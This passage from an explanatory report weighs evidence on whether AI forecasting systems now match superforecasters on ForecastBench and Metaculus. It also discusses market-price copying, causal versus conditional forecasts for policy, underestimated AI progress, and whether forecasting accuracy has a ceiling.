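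AI systems caught up a few months before that central date. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, built on much the same plan as the one Chen helped design in 2024, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By the time Harford wrote in the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

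The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 14% of the time. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't establish it either.

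To show that two forecasters are equally good, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and then show that all plausible differences are smaller. ForecastBench's data are not precise enough for a strict version of this test. On market questions, Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' lead over the market and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi's, so either the superforecasters or Cassi could be well ahead of the other. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

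### Is the human baseline fair?

The main critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its first objection in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are measured against date from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison relies on extrapolation and gets less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

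Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone". Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, went further and stated that they did not work in teams. But according to Karger and colleagues' paper, about halfway through the nine days the researchers moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question.

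The company's argument about group size is stronger. It says that even a basic client job typically uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the benchmark's average. It also says that it combines their forecasts in a structured way and lets them update as news arrives. An AI system that matches the ForecastBench baseline might still be less accurate than such a team.

The choice of questions may also favour machines. Dataset questions have long histories and clear base rates, and their templates are public, so developers can design systems around them. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions, which is why it considered Cassi's result on market questions important. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much like dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The example fits, but the company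 doesn't show how common such questions are.

The evidence for AI has become stronger on dataset questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters in March but that three had since fallen back. It called this noise in a small sample. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

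### Copying the market price

GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are accurate, so copying them earns a good score, but that score is little evidence of whether a model can forecast. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not address whether the new leaders were also copying prices.

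According to Dominus, the superforecasters were also given market prices, called freeze values, with their market questions, and some of their written explanations referred to these prices. The useful comparison is therefore how much each forecaster, human or AI, improved on the market price.

Dominus tried to measure this for the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions on 11 August 2026. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its Brier score and the market's, then repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of its questions to see how much the average could vary by chance. With 527 tests, a few entries would probably look better than the market by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

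The test compared the 442 with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but that price, the freeze value, was ten days older. Where both prices are known, the freeze value scored 0.0843 and the newer price 0.0767, so the older price is easier to beat. Someone who submitted the freeze value unchanged every time would have had an index of about 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better, although this simpler count does not account for chance. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament entrants have tools and could look it up. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the analysis.

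Before the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) passed the test. Dominus argues that these results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked highly on much of the same data.

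Cassi's index was 5.7 points above what copying the freeze value would earn, so Cassi was probably doing more than copying. It may still have relied on market prices. For example, when several markets cover the same event, a system could improve on one market's price by using another's.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the freeze value. The median index on market questions was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. These models would have scored higher if they had submitted the price unchanged.

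The *Financial Times* backtested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 to look for independent judgment. By Good Judgment's account, the system did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices as a main source. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast of a likely event is weak evidence of skill, even at 100%. The test was also small, because the Fed makes only about eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

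### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline. In each season of its bot tournament, it pays ten top forecasters, called Pro Forecasters, to answer some of the same questions as the bots at about the same time. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

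| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

The intervals up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros have won every time, but their last two wins were well within the range of chance. The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be chance, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. Easier questions could explain part of it, because they leave less room for one team to beat another. Good Judgment's July reply cited Metaculus as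 finding that Pros led "by a large margin". That was no longer true of the spring season, but Metaculus didn't publish *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* until September.

People still do better in the individual rankings. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros did better than every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so only the best bots nearly tied with them. The tournament has to use questions that resolve within months, so it doesn't test long-range forecasting.

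Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are equal to the best humans. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". For the Cup, he linked to a September report in *The Economist*.

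A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Preseen's bot had fallen from third in the spring Cup to about 40th partway through the summer Cup. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

It is also unclear whether bots will keep improving once they match the best people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, bots' scores should level off near those of the best human teams. Two near-ties in a row could mean that bots have reached that limit or that they are about to pull ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, one to two more years of results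 should settle the question.

### Reported trading profits

Some start-up founders cite trading returns instead of benchmark scores. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, the company that had criticized earlier claims of superhuman forecasting, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own reports, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

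Even if the profits are real, they measure something different from a benchmark score. ForecastBench requires a system to answer every question, including those where the market price is already about right, while a trader can bet only where the price looks wrong. Software can also check hundreds of markets a week, far more than a person could, so a bot could make money without forecasting better than the people it bets against. The founder with the $2 million did not expect to repeat that profit, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

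## Using automated forecasts in AI strategy and policy

Few institutions hire superforecasters, because a single question can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Karger and colleagues cite cost and delay among their reasons for automating forecasting. They add that many important questions, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, have no data series for a statistical model to extend. A cheap, fast automated forecaster could cover questions that nobody would convene an expert panel to answer.

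Scott Alexander tested FutureSearch's forecasting system for his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked the system how likely it was that the US infection rate would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. Its reasons included the number of viruses that cause colds, which is more than 200, and the lack of routine surveillance that could confirm a fall. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, so the trial is better evidence about price than about accuracy.

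Alexander expects businesses to consult such systems about new products and defence analysts to cite them in support of new weapons. He is less hopeful about elected politicians, who already ignore advice that experts agree on. In his later essay, he suggests that AI safety could adopt automated forecasts quickly, because many people in the field already take forecasting seriously. Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander passes on a claim from a reader with only "minimal inside information" that AI companies already take strategic advice from unreleased internal models.

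### Why a policy choice needs a causal forecast

An ordinary forecast gives the chance that something will happen, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make. They could ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a serious AI accident if the legislature passes a safety law. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead them about the law's effect, because the legislature may be more likely to pass the law when the risk of an accident is already high.

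Suppose that half of all years are dangerous and half are calm. The legislature passes a safety law in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. The law cuts the chance of harm from 40% to 30% in dangerous years and from 10% to 5% in calm ones. Over 1,000 such years, the average results would be:

| | Years with the law | Harm follows in | Years without the law | Harm follows in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
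| Dangerous | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Calm | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Harm follows in 25% of years with the law and 16% of years without it, even though the law makes harm less likely whether the danger is high or low. The rate is higher with the law because the legislature mostly passes it when the danger is already high. A forecaster who gave these two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a government that treated the difference between them as the law's effect would repeal a law that reduces harm.

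The causal question is how often harm would follow if someone imposed the law regardless of the danger. Statisticians write this with "do":

P(harm | law) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25%

P(harm | do(law)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%

If the legislature never passed the law, harm would occur in 25% of years (half of 40% plus half of 10%). The law therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, but it appears to raise the risk by 9 points in the conditional forecasts.

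Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the example, a system would make separate forecasts for dangerous and calm years, then weight them by how common each kind of year is. Ten yes-or-no background conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but automated forecasts at $8 each would cover them all for about $8,200. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list of conditions omits something that affects both the law and the harm.

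### How well models handle linked events

For each of ForecastBench's questions about two events, a model had to give the probability of both, of neither, and of each without the other. A conditional forecast follows by division:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Some pairs were almost unrelated, such as a record high for the American stock market and a World Cup win for Spain, while others were closely linked, such as a stock market record and a recession. The models of 2024 did badly on these questions. With them included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model scored 0.130, which widened the gap between them from 0.026 to 0.054.

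Karger and colleagues calculated the superforecasters' answers to the combination questions by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events, as if the events were independent. This probably understates how well the superforecasters would have done if they had answered the questions themselves. The public's forecasts, multiplied in the same way, scored 0.096, although the public had only tied with the best model on single questions. The models might therefore have done better by ignoring the links between events and multiplying their own forecasts.

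About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand the task. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement. They think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, even though it has probably matched them on ForecastBench's ordinary questions. The experts are preparing a new test.

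AI systems also make contradictory forecasts, because they usually answer each question separately. A system might give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win of the first kind is also a win of the second. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. On ForecastBench questions, this improved GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 and cut three measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Adjusting the numbers without reading the reasoning removed every contradiction but improved the score by only about 3%, so consistent forecasts are not necessarily accurate.

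In the real world, nobody can observe the same year both with and without a law. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for instance, how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the copy run.

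In one check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely changed (0.165 against 0.169). When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was not just responding to the conditional wording, but a model that responds strongly to a condition does not necessarily forecast accurately. They call these tests demonstrations. Models' scores on the game's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so skill in the game is at best a rough guide to skill outside it.

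### Forecasts of AI progress

AI strategy depends heavily on how fast AI will improve, and forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but also underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 94% by September.

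The largest forecasting error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

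Some experts told Alexander that there is nothing to explain, because good forecasters sometimes miss. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. A series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, though not as strong as the same number of independent misses. Faster progress raises both test scores and revenue, so someone who misjudged the underlying trend would get many questions wrong at once. Todd explains his own errors in much the same way. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

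People who extended the trends did better, but that skill may matter less in future. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters with good records on AI earned them on technical questions and did much worse on politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI develops. Forecasting questions about AI are also hard to write. One remedy, described in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), is to replace a vague question with several precise, overlapping ones and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work and still fails for some concepts.

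### Predicting which research will work

Chen also co-authored *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. The ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking a model, or getting past its safety training. The right answer was the idea that had performed better on more of the benchmarks in a published paper.

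The researchers took both ideas in each pair from the same paper, so that the experimental conditions matched. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 other pairs that people had checked. At least one idea in each test pair was published after the model's cut-off date. A search agent also gave the model summaries of related earlier papers.

With those summaries but no training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right. Training on the outcomes raised this to 77%. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. Independent coin tosses would score 25% under that rule, so the untrained model's 51.9% is somewhat better than the same score on an ordinary two-choice test.

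They also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs in natural-language processing. The system got 29 right (64.4%), and a majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, gave 27 (60.0%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. A further test used 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which ruled out leaked results. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

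Papers usually report that the new method won, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also checked 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized ideas. Accuracy averaged 68.5% on questions where a shortcut would have given the wrong answer, so the system was not relying heavily on any of them. The researchers can't rule out other shortcuts.

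Predictions like these could help a safety team that has twenty ideas but only enough computing power to test five. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas, so even modest accuracy could save a lot of work. But the method learns from benchmark results, and some safety questions have no agreed benchmark. Also, if nobody tries an idea because the system ranked it low, the system can't learn whether that ranking was a mistake.

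The same tool would speed up AI development in general, which is the purpose Wen and colleagues give for it. They propose using it as a reward model, which scores an AI system's research ideas so that training can favour the promising ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports training small models to match or beat leading ones on a similar task, and makes the same proposal. It does not yet measure how much the predictions improve the search for ideas.

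### The dispute over a ceiling

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams that use simple automated tools. They argue that computers far surpass people at chess because speed matters much more there than in most tasks. If chance causes most of the error in forecasting, as they believe, then nearly all of a good team's Brier score comes from the irreducible term, *p*(1 − *p*), and AI can remove little from the forecaster's own error, (*f* − *p*)². They admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If AI won only by being better calibrated, the two sides could still disagree about who was right.

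Daniel Reeves also expects a ceiling. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He and his co-authors had found that prediction markets were only slightly better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and box-office takings. But he expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, so he would not take a plateau in forecasting as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI.

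Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He replies to Reeves that sports leagues deliberately keep contests even, which makes them unusually hard to predict. The sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's Pro Forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. This shows that the sports results don't set the limit for geopolitics, but it doesn't show how far above the Pros that limit is. He estimates, very roughly, that for events that go on to happen, the best possible AI would raise a market's 50% forecast to between 54% and 62% on average. If AI levels off, policymakers will still benefit from having many more questions answered, but the answers won't be better than a good human team could give.

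### Relying on the forecasts

Strategists often need forecasts that nobody can check in time, and a good record on questions about next month is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2040. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data, while the longer-range ones that call for more judgment are still open. The simulated games give some idea of how accuracy declines over longer ranges. Nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

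If many institutions consult the same few models, they will make the same mistakes. Similar answers from two companies' systems may look like independent confirmation even when both systems rely on similar models and news. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, expects rival AI systems to disagree, but warns that a consensus within a government would make surprise more likely. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, gives an example from 1962, when CIA analysts without recent photographs of Cuba concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. He thinks a system trained on past events would be prone to the same error.

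Forecasts can also change what they predict. Governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella, as Brenner puts it, doesn't stop the rain. If a warning of war leads to successful diplomacy, the forecast will look wrong even if it was accurate when made. Harford points out that people often make predictions to shape the future, and he is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would control the forecasting systems.

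Harford also thinks institutions would miss some of the benefits of forecasting if they relied only on a probability that a machine produced in five minutes. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and much of its value comes from that work. He also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization.

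Alexander found it hard to defer to the systems. He asked them how likely a treaty was between the US and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. His own movement had committed money and effort to such a treaty, and he did not give up on it. He argued that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI questions before. But he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecast that conflicted with his views.

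His second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the experts' advantage was mainly on technical progress, while a treaty depends on politics. But even an accurate forecast of 1% would not show that the campaign was a waste of money. Whether it was worth the money depends on how much the campaign raises the chance of a treaty and how much good the treaty would do, and Alexander had not asked the systems about either.
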